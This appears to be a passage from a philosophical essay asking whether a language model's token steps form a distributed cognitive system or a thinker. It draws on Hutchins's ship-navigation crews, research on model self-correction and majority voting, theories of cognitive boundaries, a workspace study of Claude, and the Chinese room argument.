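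In one example, a novice had to work out at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour at 1600. The ship was already west of the harbour entrance, but he marked off four hours' sailing from the entrance. A more experienced quartermaster watching him objected that the ship couldn't go that far and return in time. If the ship was one hour from harbour, for instance, it had three hours to spare and could spend half of them sailing west, so it should turn back at 1330. The quartermaster caught the mistake because he knew the task himself. Corrections like this also train the novice, whereas a language model's weights stay the same however many mistakes it corrects in a conversation.

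The plotter's triangle, which grows when one of the three lines of position is wrong, is a less reliable check when all three lines have the same error. Suppose a ship is at one corner of a square with one-mile sides, and there are landmarks at the other three corners. If the compass reads 10 degrees too high, all three lines are wrong, but they still meet at a single point about a quarter of a mile from the ship, so the plotter would see a perfect fix.

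Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the work without doing any of the computation. He checks whether the result matches the ship's actual surroundings, which nobody else can be relied on to do. But this leaves the crew with one fewer capable worker, and the evaluator may notice an error much later than someone involved in the work would have.

### What a second check is worth

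Suppose two people check a page of figures, and each misses 20 per cent of the errors. If the page has 100 errors, the first checker leaves 20. When the second checker's misses have nothing to do with the first's, he misses a fifth of those 20, and 4 errors remain. If both overlook exactly the same errors, all 20 remain and the second check was a waste of time. We can write the cases in between as

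$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

where *m* is the share that each checker misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* = 0.2, a correlation of 0 gives 4 per cent, 0.5 gives 12 per cent, and 1 gives 20 per cent.

A crew needs people who check in different ways, not just several people checking. The plotter's check is useful because he does something different with the bearing and is likely to miss different errors. Still, the crew's checks aren't fully independent, since everyone relies on the same compass and chart, and many of them learned the job on the same bridge.

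### When communication makes a group worse

People who talk to one another may also start to make the same mistakes. Hutchins studied this in *Cognition in the Wild* with computer simulations in which each network stands for one person trying to interpret a situation. *Interpretation formation as Constraint Satisfaction* (Hutchins, 2020), an extract from the book, describes an interpretation as a set of hypotheses that support or exclude one another. If a lookout sees a light ahead at night, for example, "it is a buoy" supports "it will stay where it is" and excludes "it is a fishing boat". Evidence makes some hypotheses more or less likely, and the network adjusts the others until they all fit one another and the evidence as well as they can.

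Even a single network shows confirmation bias: it discounts evidence against the interpretation it has begun to form. Hutchins then connected the networks and increased their persuasiveness, or how strongly they influenced one another, from run to run. *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (Hutchins, 2020) reports that groups of networks quickly settled on one of the available interpretations and then responded only a little to new evidence. Smart, Sycara and Richardson report in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model* that the bias became extreme when the networks communicated from the outset, because their influence on one another pushed each towards agreement before it had given the evidence due weight.

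Results varied with the pattern of communication. *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020) describes a version in which one network has authority and receives messages from all the others, which don't exchange messages with one another. That network follows the weight of the others' reports, although persuasive networks can shift it towards their own interpretation.

The simulated networks greatly simplify conversation. UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5*, a reading guide for students, points out that the first half of Hutchins's chapter shows sailors negotiating what a message means, with help from whatever is around them. The networks only strengthen or weaken each other's hypotheses.

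Smart's group later built a similar model, based on psychological research into how people make their beliefs consistent. In one test, four agents had to decide whether an unseen animal was a cat or a bird. All four began by expecting a bird, although their combined clues pointed to a cat. Without communication, two agents settled on the cat, one settled on the bird, and one remained undecided. When they shared their beliefs at every step, all four settled on the bird. Communicating only in the early steps had much the same effect, while communicating late changed little. This supports Hutchins's result, but the two models are closely related, so they could share a flaw.

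A rather different simulation points the same way. Smart, Huynh and colleagues, in *Collective Cognition*, describe work by Glinton and colleagues in which agents judge whether a single statement is true. Some have sensors that are occasionally wrong, and the rest depend on what their neighbours report. If an agent believes the statement with probability *P*, and thinks a neighbour's report is right with probability *c*, the ordinary rule for updating on a report of "true" is

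$$P' = \frac{Pc}{Pc + (1-P)(1-c)}$$

Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.5 and decides at 0.8. It needs four agreeing reports, treated as independent, if its trust in each report, *c*, is 0.6, but only one if *c* is 0.85. With *c* at 0.85, the agent's neighbours may also change their beliefs after hearing its new belief once, so a single faulty sensor reading can spread through the whole group. In Glinton and colleagues' simulations, this effect of high trust was weaker in hierarchical networks.

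A chain of thought resembles the condition in which Hutchins's networks did worst. Each step can draw on nearly everything before it, and the steps are never worked out separately. Language models sometimes behave as the simulation would suggest. After a model states something false, its next sentences often agree with it, a pattern researchers call hallucination snowballing.

### The same error in someone else's message

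Language models may fail to correct an error because they lack the relevant knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, distinguishes these causes by giving a model the same error in two places. In the simplest case, a user asks what 1 + 1 is. If Tsui writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's own reply, the model ends its reply there. If the user's message contains the same words, the model objects and gives the answer as 2, which shows that it had the knowledge to correct the error in its own reply.

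Tsui used 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which another model had inserted errors, and 448 harder problems with real errors from language models. He measures a model's blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. A model with 80 per cent accuracy on the user's errors and 40 per cent on its own has a blind spot of 50 per cent. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

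Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of some of these models and of their counterparts trained or set to reason at length.

| Model | Error left as it is | "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
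| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

Every case in these tests contains an error, so prompting a model to reconsider is unlikely to do harm. A good evaluator on a ship also has to leave correct position fixes alone.

Reasoning models had only a small blind spot, and some corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in the user's message. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, for instance, solved 91.6 per cent of the school problems when the error was in its own reply and 88.9 per cent when it was in the user's message. Tsui attributes the smaller blind spot to training. In several common collections of training examples, the typical reply contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example contains 30 of them in one collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. After he trained a small Llama model on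 5,306 of these traces, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. Almost none of the traces were about mathematics, so the model had probably learned to go back over its work rather than how to do the calculations.

Tsui also found that the internal states of two small models differed depending on whether an error was in their own reply or in a user's message. When he shifted these states towards the pattern for a user's message, the models corrected more errors, although the text had not changed. A stronger shift sometimes made the Llama model write the marker that opens a new reply before correcting the error, as if it were replying to someone else's message. "Wait" barely moved the states in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

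These models met two of Seifert and Hutchins's conditions, since they had access to the error and the knowledge to correct it. "Wait" seems to supply attention, and the shift in the internal states looks a little like a change of perspective. But moving an error into the user's message also gives the model a fresh reply to deal with it in. Tsui can't separate the effect of the move from the effect of the fresh reply, so he limits his claim to conversational roles. The experiment doesn't show that a model recognizes some words as its own and protects them.

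### Checking again

Reasoning models often go back over an answer several times. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested methods of self-correction on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. Repeated correction consistently improved the answers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, but the gains shrank as the chain of corrections grew.

The gains from added checks can shrink whether or not the checks miss the same errors. If a model makes 1,000 errors and each check independently catches 80 per cent of those left, three checks catch 800, then 160, then 32. If every check misses the same 200 errors, they catch 800, then none, then none. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know what share of the remaining errors each new check catches.

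Checks can also do harm by replacing right answers with wrong ones. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, a check that corrects 10 per cent of the wrong answers but spoils 3 per cent of the right ones gains 20 right answers and loses 24, leaving the model worse off. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, reports several studies in which models could not correct their mistakes, or even detect them, under at least some conditions. It also reports that many papers had not run experiments suited to their research questions.

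Language models may sometimes appear to re-check an answer that is already settled. In the experiment by Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b usually kept its answer even when some of the numbers it had written after its jump in confidence were wrong. This is good if the model detected the wrong numbers and disregarded them, but the result would be the same if the answer was already settled and the later sentences only looked like a check.

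### Voting among separate chains

Another way to catch errors is to have the model solve a problem several times from the beginning and take the most common answer. The attempts share the same weights and prompt, but each is generated without access to the others. This resembles Hutchins's version with one network in authority, except that every attempt counts equally in the vote, however persuasive it is.

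Whether voting helps depends on how the errors are spread over the problems. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time and we take the majority of three chains. If it has an 80 per cent chance on every problem, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

or about 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose the model always solves four-fifths of the problems and always makes the same mistake on the rest. A single chain is still right 80 per cent of the time, but so is the majority, and a hundred chains would do no better. Voting can even make things worse. On a problem where each chain has a 40 per cent chance of being right and all the wrong ones give the same answer, the majority of three is right only about 35 per cent of the time.

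The chains are independent in that the selector makes separate random draws for each one, but this lets the vote remove only the errors that come from unlucky draws. If the weights produce a wrong interpretation of a problem, most of the chains will share it, and the vote will make the wrong answer look well supported.

Hutchins's simulations help explain why separate reasoning chains may agree too easily. His networks, when they did not communicate, reached different interpretations if they differed in the links between their hypotheses, the evidence they received, or their starting state. Chains from one model share the same weights, prompt and starting state, so only random sampling can make them differ. Repeated runs by Du and colleagues suggest that this sampling often makes little difference.

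### Shared weights and shared text

The steps of one chain have even more in common than separate chains do, because they also share the text. The most direct evidence on whether steps miss the same mistakes comes from a smaller test in Self-Correction Bench, which used mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. Tsui showed each model its own mistakes again in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them and missed the rest a second time.

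In the example of the two checkers, if the first misses 20 per cent of all errors and the second misses 89 to 96 per cent of those, about 18 to 19 per cent get past both. That is much closer to the 20 per cent we would expect if the misses coincided than to the 4 per cent we would expect if they were independent.

This calculation assumes that the second check normally works well. If it missed nine errors in ten regardless of who made them, the result would be consistent with the two checks being independent. But three models that Tsui lists reached the right answer in 30 to 96 per cent of cases when a user's message contained an inserted error. The comparison is rough because the problems and models differed, but it suggests that models are much worse at catching errors they have already missed than errors that come from elsewhere.

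The main evidence for independence comes from reasoning models, which corrected errors in their own replies about as often as errors in a user's message. Shared weights and a shared text therefore don't prevent one step from correcting another. The response to "Wait" shows that a small change in the text can make the same weights handle an error quite differently. A later step may also check a number with a different calculation, for example by dividing 378 by 14 to test whether the result is 27. This is a little like the plotter noticing a wrong bearing because he has to draw it.

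But these experiments mostly used errors that the tested model hadn't made. Another model had inserted the mistakes in the school problems, and the harder problems came from an existing collection. A reasoning model that corrects these errors is more like a sailor who finds a colleague's mistake in his log than one who finds a mistake he made himself. The tests show that later steps can repair errors in the text, but they provide much less evidence about errors that come from the shared weights.

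I think a model's reasoning steps are closer to checkers who miss the same mistakes, at least when the model has learned something wrong. If sampling happens to produce an improbable wrong number, a later step has a better chance of catching it, because the model would probably have written a different number. A crew makes both kinds of error too, but it can assign someone with different experience to the chart.

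For a language model, the closest equivalent to a check by another crew member is an external check. The 2024 survey found that self-correction works on tasks where reliable external feedback is available. A program that runs the model's code, or a calculator that multiplies 27 by 14, does not depend on the weights that produced the mistake. Another language model may be less reliable as a check because it may have learned the same error from similar training data.

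## Judging whether the steps form one cognitive system

Having a second sailor check the work helps a navigation crew because the check comes from a different person. A language model's token steps are much less separate from one another than sailors are, as their shared mistakes suggest.

| | Crew member | Token step |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Stays on the team from one fix to the next and remembers earlier ones | Ends after adding one token, and leaves behind that token and new entries in the cache |
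| Differing skills | A novice takes bearings, while an experienced sailor plots | Every step uses the same weights, so only the text and cache make its work different |
| Parallel work | Two bearing takers can sight landmarks at the same moment | Each step in a chain has to wait for the token before it |
| Own aims | May want to get promoted, go home or avoid blame | No known aims beyond those that any other step would have in its place |
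| Ability to monitor others | Can watch a colleague at work and interrupt | Can read what earlier steps left, but can't interrupt them |
| Replaceability | A replacement needs training and brings different habits | Any copy of the model can take over from the same text, apart from rounding differences |

The lack of parallel work matters least, since sailors who worked strictly in turn would still be a crew. The lack of differing skills matters much more. If we save the text and cache after five steps and load them on another machine an hour later, the sixth step will assign the same probabilities there, apart from rounding. We are more likely to find specialists working side by side inside a single pass, where many attention heads process the same tokens at once.

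### A crew, a worker with a notebook, or a machine in a loop

If the steps work as a crew, different steps should catch different errors, and the result should change if one step takes another's place. Tsui's models missed about nine-tenths of their own uncorrected mistakes when they saw them again, which is weak evidence that the steps work this way. A group of different models that check one another's work would be more like a crew.

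A worker with a notebook knows things that aren't in it, so he can carry on for a while if he loses it, and he may notice if someone forges an entry. To favour this description, we would need evidence that the process retains information about the task that its notes don't determine. Qasim and colleagues found that their small models had no memory of the conversation beyond what the weights and the text could reproduce. The weights add knowledge that isn't in the notes, but it is the same in every conversation. A better comparison would be a worker with a good education and a notebook, but no other memory of the day so far.

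The third description, a machine running a loop, is literally true. It implies that the same text and cache will always lead to the same probabilities, and apart from rounding they do. But the program that calculates Catalan numbers is also a machine running a loop, so we can't use this description to judge whether the machine is a cognitive system. The description would be enough if we could explain the answers without saying what any of the tokens stand for. In the television problem that Lanham and colleagues used, however, the model carried a changed percentage through to its result, while rewording the reasoning in other tests made little difference. To explain both results, we have to treat the written number as a percentage that the model then uses.

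### How much the parts interact

Three things could count as the whole system. The smallest is a single forward pass. The next is the model with its text and cache during one response. The largest also includes the user and any tools the model calls, such as a calculator or search engine.

Hollan and colleagues count whatever helps get the task done as part of a cognitive process, but this doesn't tell us where the process ends. Hutchins places the system's boundary at a "steep gradient" in the density of interaction among media, where interaction means that one representation transforms into another (*Cognition in the Wild*, quoted in Rupert 2019, *What Is a Cognitive System?*).

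The figures for Qwen3-8B give a rough idea of the gradient. After 8,000 tokens, each new pass reads nearly 1.2 gigabytes of cached states, while a user who types a 50-token message every few minutes adds about 850 bits with each message. Far more data therefore moves between passes than between the response and the user, which makes the model with its text and cache the best of the three candidates on this test. A tool can change that, because if a search returns twenty pages in a second, later passes can read them as closely as the model's own words. However, these figures measure only how much data moves, and copying a large file moves a lot of data without transforming any representation.

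### How the task decides

Magnus (2007), in *Distributed Cognition and the Task of Science*, begins with the task, which in his example is multiplying 372 by 821. He can't do this in his head. With pencil and paper, he can multiply 372 by 8, by 2 and by 1, write each result in the right column, and add them up to get 305,412. He concludes that he, the pencil and the paper form a system that does the multiplication. Only his way of carrying out the task is distributed; the task itself doesn't require this arrangement, since someone better at mental arithmetic could use the same method without paper.

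Magnus counts a process as distributed cognition if its task would count as cognition when carried out by a single mind and the process extends beyond a single organism. The first condition excludes a patient attached to a dialysis machine, because cleaning the blood isn't a cognitive task even when the kidneys do it.

A language model's response easily passes this test. Multiplying 27 by 14 is a cognitive task when a person does it, and the model does it in a data centre, outside any organism. But a pocket calculator passes for the same reasons. Magnus was thinking of people who use tools, and his condition about organisms excludes very little when no organism is involved.

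Magnus's account is more useful for showing that whether a process counts as distributed cognition depends on how we describe its task. In a double-blind drug trial, neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug. Magnus says the trial is distributed cognition if the task is to find out whether the drug works, but not if the task is to run a double-blind trial, because a single mind couldn't keep the necessary secrets from itself. A language model completes the task of predicting one token in a single pass, but finding 27 × 14 may take three steps. If a user asks for a hotel room, working out which room is cheapest is a cognitive task, but booking it isn't. Sentences that only confirm an answer the model has already settled on don't help find it, though they may still help with a different task, such as explaining the answer to the user.

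One objection is that cognition happens only in minds. Magnus offers three replies and doesn't choose between them. Minds may be larger than individual people, cognition in this sense may not need a mind, or the process may merely resemble cognition, in ways we can specify. On either of the last two replies, we could call the steps a cognitive system without calling them a thinker.

### What lasts from one task to the next

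Rupert thinks a cognitive system has to last longer than a single task. He considers flexibility the heart of intelligence, so he looks for a set of mechanisms that contribute in overlapping combinations to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. For each kind of behaviour, he considers probabilities of the form

$$P(A \text{ contributes} \mid B \text{ contributes})$$

where *A* and *B* are mechanisms or groups of mechanisms. He ranks all the probabilities, looks for a natural gap between the high and low ones, and counts how often each mechanism appears above it. The mechanisms that appear often make up the cognitive system. When someone avoids obstacles, for example, a mechanism that detects edges will almost always contribute if one that works out shapes from shading does. Four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour already give 50 probabilities, so this is a definition and not a calculation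 that anyone could carry out for a whole person.

We can try a much simpler version on a language model that answers 100 requests (invented figures):

| Kind of request | Requests | Weights contribute | Text and cache machinery contributes | Calculator contributes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Translation | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Summary | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

When the weights contribute, the machinery for text and cache also contributes with probability 1, whatever the kind of request. The calculator's probability is 0.5 for arithmetic and 0 for other requests. Rupert's test tends to exclude special-purpose tools like the calculator, though he allows that a phone might qualify if its owner used it for enough different things. For the same reason, a command line might count as part of a programming assistant that uses it for nearly everything.

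Rupert's test counts the weights as part of the cognitive system but excludes any particular text, such as "27 × 14, 270", which contributes to one response and then disappears. But the machinery that stores and reads text contributes to every response, just as the weights do. A person's notebook fails the test because people do most things without one, whereas a language model can't answer anything without its text. If the machinery belongs to the system, the tokens seem more like passing states of the system than objects outside it, as a thought is a passing state of a person. One could object that a text store isn't a mechanism in Rupert's sense.

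The test also requires a history of varied behaviour, and Rupert says that "all bets are off" without one. A response that only multiplies 27 by 14 has no such history, and neither does a single pass. So his test picks out the model and the software that runs it, over many requests, rather than any of our three candidates.

The philosopher Andy Clark takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that people use whatever resources will solve a problem with the least effort, so their cognitive systems grow and shrink with the task. On this view, the calculator is part of the system while the model is using it. Rupert replies that even Clark has to accept a lasting system inside the person to explain how people use their tools, and that we then gain nothing by calling the person and the tools a further system.

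Rupert's reply works less well for a language model. Psychologists can explain a great deal by studying what happens inside one person, but a single pass through a model produces only one token. A proof or a conversation takes many tokens, so we need the loop to explain the behaviour.

Clark also objects that Rupert's test would break up a mind made of isolated modules. Rupert answers that mechanisms can contribute together without interacting, just as two people may reliably give to the same charity without influencing each other. This keeps the modules in one mind, but it could also make a data centre's cooling part of the cognitive system, since the cooling contributes to every response. Rupert counts only mechanisms that contribute "distinctively" to intelligent behaviour. This presumably excludes the cooling, but the test then depends heavily on what "distinctively" means.

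### Being connected and being a part

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that many arguments for larger cognitive systems seem to treat whatever affects a cognitive process as part of it. A young sunflower turns to follow the sun, but that doesn't make the sun part of the plant. Similarly, a written 270 may affect what a model does next without being part of its cognition. They argue that we need to know what makes a process cognitive before we can say how far it extends.

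Adams and Aizawa hold that cognitive processes involve, among other things, representations whose meaning doesn't come from other people's conventions. The numeral 270 doesn't meet this requirement, because its meaning comes only from how people use it. Philosophers dispute whether a model's internal states have meaning of their own. If they do, the cached states should qualify too, and Adams and Aizawa's boundary would fall between the cache and the text. If not, no part of the model qualifies, and the user would be the only part of the largest candidate system that does.

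Defenders reply that something counts as part of a cognitive system because of the role it plays, not just because it is connected to the system. Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* retells the best-known example, by Clark and Chalmers. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street. Otto has a poor memory, so he looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. If the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude it just because it is outside his head.

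Experiments can test this role in a language model. When Bogdan and colleagues hid one sentence of a calculation, a much later sentence changed, so the earlier result was available for later use, like a memory. This doesn't meet Adams and Aizawa's demand about meaning, but their demand may be too strict. People also do silent arithmetic with numerals whose meaning is conventional, and few would deny that this is cognition.

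### When a group does more than its members

Ludwig criticizes *Recognizing Group Cognition* (2010), by Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone. They take particular capacities, such as remembering or solving problems, and ask whether a group's organization gives it those capacities beyond the sum of its members' abilities, rather than looking for a general mark of the cognitive. A crew's ability to find the ship's position, unlike its total weight, depends on how the crew is organized, and the crew would lose that ability if the recorder stopped talking to the plotter.

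A chain of thought also depends on organization. If a model wrote 378 before 270 and 108, it couldn't have used them to get 378. But this organization lies in the order of the results, because the chain has no members with different abilities to arrange. Exchanging two copies of a model changes nothing, whereas exchanging a novice and a plotter may ruin a navigation team's position fix.

In *Macrocognition* (2013), Bryce Huebner defends group minds but rejects three kinds of case: those in which a group merely carries out the plans of a few powerful people, those in which its behaviour arises from simple rules that its members follow, and those in which it has only the same kinds of capacities as its members. A language model's response has no leader among its steps, and a pass through 36 layers is not a simple rule. The third limit is harder to apply. With written steps, a model can solve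 some problems that a single pass probably can't, but this could count as a new kind of capacity or more of the same, depending on how finely we sort capacities. The same difficulty arises with Hutchins's crew, since one sailor can do the whole job alone in open water.

Ludwig's argument against group agents can settle the case of token steps only if the steps are themselves agents. Rupert raises a different doubt in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019). He grants that some groups may have lasting mechanisms that combine flexibly, as his own test requires. But using the same word for what groups and individuals do doesn't make it the same kind of thing, just as people use "jade" for two different minerals. He suggests checking whether small changes to a good model of one process make it a good model of the other. For example, physicists can describe many other oscillating systems by adding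 friction and a driving force to the equation for a pendulum. He ends up pessimistic about the case for groups.

An account of how crews solve problems would pass Rupert's check only if it could also explain chains of thought with small changes. The evidence on errors makes this unlikely, because much of a crew's error correction comes from differences between people. An account of one person checking their own written work might need fewer changes.

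### Where the verdicts differ

| Test | Single pass | Model with text and cache, one response | Model, text and cache with tools and user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchins: where interaction thins out | Too small, because the cache carries heavy traffic across its edge | Best fit | Fits while a tool exchanges a lot with the model |
| Magnus: a cognitive task | Yes, if one pass completes the task | Yes, if the task is to solve the problem | Yes, if the shared task is cognitive |
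| Rupert: mechanisms that last across tasks | No | Only the lasting machinery, not the particular text | Usually excludes the tools and user |
| Adams and Aizawa: meaning of its own | Only if internal states have it | The text stays outside | The user qualifies, but the tools don't |
| Theiner and colleagues: organization | Yes | Yes, through the order of results | Yes, if the parts depend on one another |
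| Huebner: limits on group minds | Not a group in the ordinary sense | Unclear | Doubtful if the tools and model only carry out the user's plan |

Hutchins and Rupert disagree largely because they ask different questions. Hutchins wants to explain how a particular job got done, while Rupert wants to know what remains for the next one. After a ship docks, the pencilled lines on its chart have no further use, but any explanation of how it reached harbour has to include them.

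If we choose the system by what it explains, its boundary depends on the task. A single pass may be enough to explain a recalled fact, while a long calculation also requires the text and cache. If a calculator supplied 378, we must include the calculator too, and Trott warns that it would be misleading to say the language model can do the arithmetic. He would also include the web pages a model opened to answer a question, but not the whole Internet. Adams and Aizawa could accept all these judgements about explanation and still deny that the text is cognitive.

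### The objection that there is no reasoning to distribute

All these tests assume that the model is doing something worth calling reasoning. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, denies this. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function *κ* that takes a text *x* and gives a probability for every possible next token. Someone who reasons logically should reach the same conclusion if we reword a problem without changing its logic. Højer writes this condition as

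$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\, \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon$$

where *t(x)* is the reworded text, *V* measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and *ε* is the largest difference we are willing to accept. Suppose a model gives 378 a probability of 0.97 after "27 × 14" and 0.90 after "14 × 27", and the rest goes to the same wrong answer both times. The distance is 0.07. Training rewards a model for matching its data and doesn't guarantee a small distance, and Højer cites several studies in which models broke logical consistency. He also cites work in which chains of thought with invalid contents still improved results on certain tasks. He would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistical sense.

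Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, replies that sceptics of this sort use "reasoning" in a different sense from his. He means drawing sensible conclusions across many subjects without merely repeating the training data. He asked GPT-4o what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, and it replied that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off. He offers this as an illustration of his modest standard, not as an experiment. Meeting that standard does not establish whether the model understands tables.

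Højer's formal description is correct, but it supports less than he wants it to. Knowing that a model turns text into probabilities doesn't tell us how it computes them, and it might do so by multiplying 27 by 10. Giving different answers to reworded questions doesn't distinguish models from people either. Tversky and Kahneman, whose principle of invariance Højer cites, showed that people choose differently when the same options are described differently.

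Even if we adopt Højer's word, there is still a process to distribute, because the inference that ends in 378 still goes through 270 and 108. His objection does challenge the claim that the whole is a *cognitive* system. In response, we could fall back on Magnus's suggestion that the process resembles cognition in ways we can specify.

### A workspace inside the model

Many processes can form one system only if they can share results. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialized processes that work largely in isolation, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported something similar inside Anthropic's Claude models.

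They looked for internal states that make a model likely to say a particular word, either now or later. At each layer *ℓ*, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h* with subscript *ℓ,t* is the model's state at that layer for token *t*, stored as a list of numbers, and *h* with subscript *final,t′* is the top-layer state for the same or a later token. The fraction measures how a small change in the first state alters the second, and 𝔼 averages this over many tokens in 1,000 texts. The model's last operation, which turns top-layer states into token scores, then shows which words a state favours. Gurnee and colleagues call the states made up of a few such word patterns the J-space.

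The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer, but many other processes use it. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in the J-space with the one for "French". When questioned, Claude then said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the currency before the euro. One representation therefore served several kinds of task, which is the kind of sharing Rupert's test is meant to detect. When Claude continued the passage instead, it still wrote in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

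This is strong evidence of integration inside a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues say the sharing they document happens within that pass, not through recurrent loops. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. The method is limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens.

The evidence of integration across passes is weaker. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that brain activity can sustain itself through loops, while a transformer's pass runs in one direction. They add that a model does form a loop while it writes, because each token becomes input for the next. At their suggestion, Anthropic tested sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ended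 with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at completing sequences with longer gaps between the two words, but not those in which the words were adjacent. However, a model can read a whole prompt in one pass, so a ten-word gap in a prompt doesn't mean that the model took ten token steps.

The difference between one pass and several is also less sharp than it seems. The formula includes effects on later tokens, and when a model is writing, those effects reach later passes through the cache, so the workspace may extend across steps. But the researchers calculated the effects on existing texts, where changing an internal state couldn't change the next word. The formula therefore doesn't measure the link between steps that forms when a model writes 270 and the number goes back in at the bottom layer.

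## Judging whether the system is itself a thinker

Even if a model's token steps form one cognitive system, the reasoning may belong to one thinker, to several or to nobody. The ship studies are a natural comparison, because near port a team does the navigation that one sailor often does alone.

### One navigator or a team

Seifert and Hutchins watched navigators work alone and in teams. A lone sailor who sights a lighthouse writes its bearing, 090, in the log and plots the line himself. His log and chart could look just like a team's.

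In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, Bruno Latour quotes Hutchins's point that the steps of a lone sailor's procedure depend on one another, and that in a team the same dependencies hold between people. The lone sailor has to sight a landmark before he can plot it, while a team's plotter has to wait for the recorder.

This suggests an argument about counting thinkers:

1. One person or several people can carry out the same computation.
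2. A trace of the computation lists the representations and how each one leads to the next.
3. If two traces are the same, we can't tell from them that one person did the thinking in the first case and several did in the second.

The number of thinkers could even be zero. Toon (2014) points out in *Friends at last?* that a computation doesn't depend on the physical medium that carries it out. One of his examples is the phone talker, a sailor who holds a message until its recipient is free. A silicon circuit could do that job. If we replaced the whole crew this way, with cameras for the bearing takers and a drawing machine for the plotter, the same lines would appear on the chart, and most people would say that nobody aboard had thought about them.

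One could reply that the traces match only because we have left so much out of them. Two bearing takers can work at once, and a team catches errors that a lone navigator would miss. Team members also train one another, since everyone within earshot can learn when a quartermaster corrects a novice aloud. In another passage that Latour quotes, Hutchins suggests that a group may have functions no individual could internalize, because its parts communicate differently from those of a mind.

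The reply refutes the first premise. The team and the lone navigator perform the same computation only if we describe it coarsely, as getting from landmarks to a position. A more detailed trace, with timings and the talk on the intercom, would show that several people were at work. But to count the thinkers from the trace, we also have to assume that a sailor can't be in two places at once and that each sailor is one thinker. Both assumptions come from what we know about people rather than from the trace. We have no such rule for language models, because we don't know whether a thinker would correspond to each forward pass, each conversation or each set of weights.

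A more detailed trace doesn't settle whether the team itself is a thinker. Ten people on a ship's bridge are ten thinkers, or eleven if the team is also one. The checking and training would be the same either way.

### The Chinese room

Philosophers have discussed this possible extra thinker in a simpler setting. In 1980, John Searle asked readers to imagine an English speaker who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives Searle's summary. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to the man, are questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions to pass back good answers. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

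According to the "systems reply", Searle is wrong to look for understanding in the man, who is only part of a system, because the whole system understands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also reports Searle's answer that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and Searle says he still would not understand Chinese.

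In the last chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins instead treats the room as a small social and cultural system, like the bridge of a ship. He likes the example because it clearly shows that the abilities of the whole system differ from those of the person inside. The man, the symbols and the rulebook together seem to speak Chinese, even though the man can't. In UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, a short guide for students, Hutchins says that mainstream cognitive science made a serious mistake by assuming that such systems have the same cognitive properties as the people in them.

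Hutchins traces the mistake to the origins of the computer. Alan Turing modeled his 1936 machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The paper became the machine's tape, and the person's way of working became a table of rules. Hutchins argues that the machine reproduced the handling of the symbols but left out the person, whose eyes and hands had been part of the process. Cognitive scientists then used the computer as a model of what happens inside a person's head. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins calls this a category error, because it attributes the properties of a person interacting with the world to whatever is inside the person.

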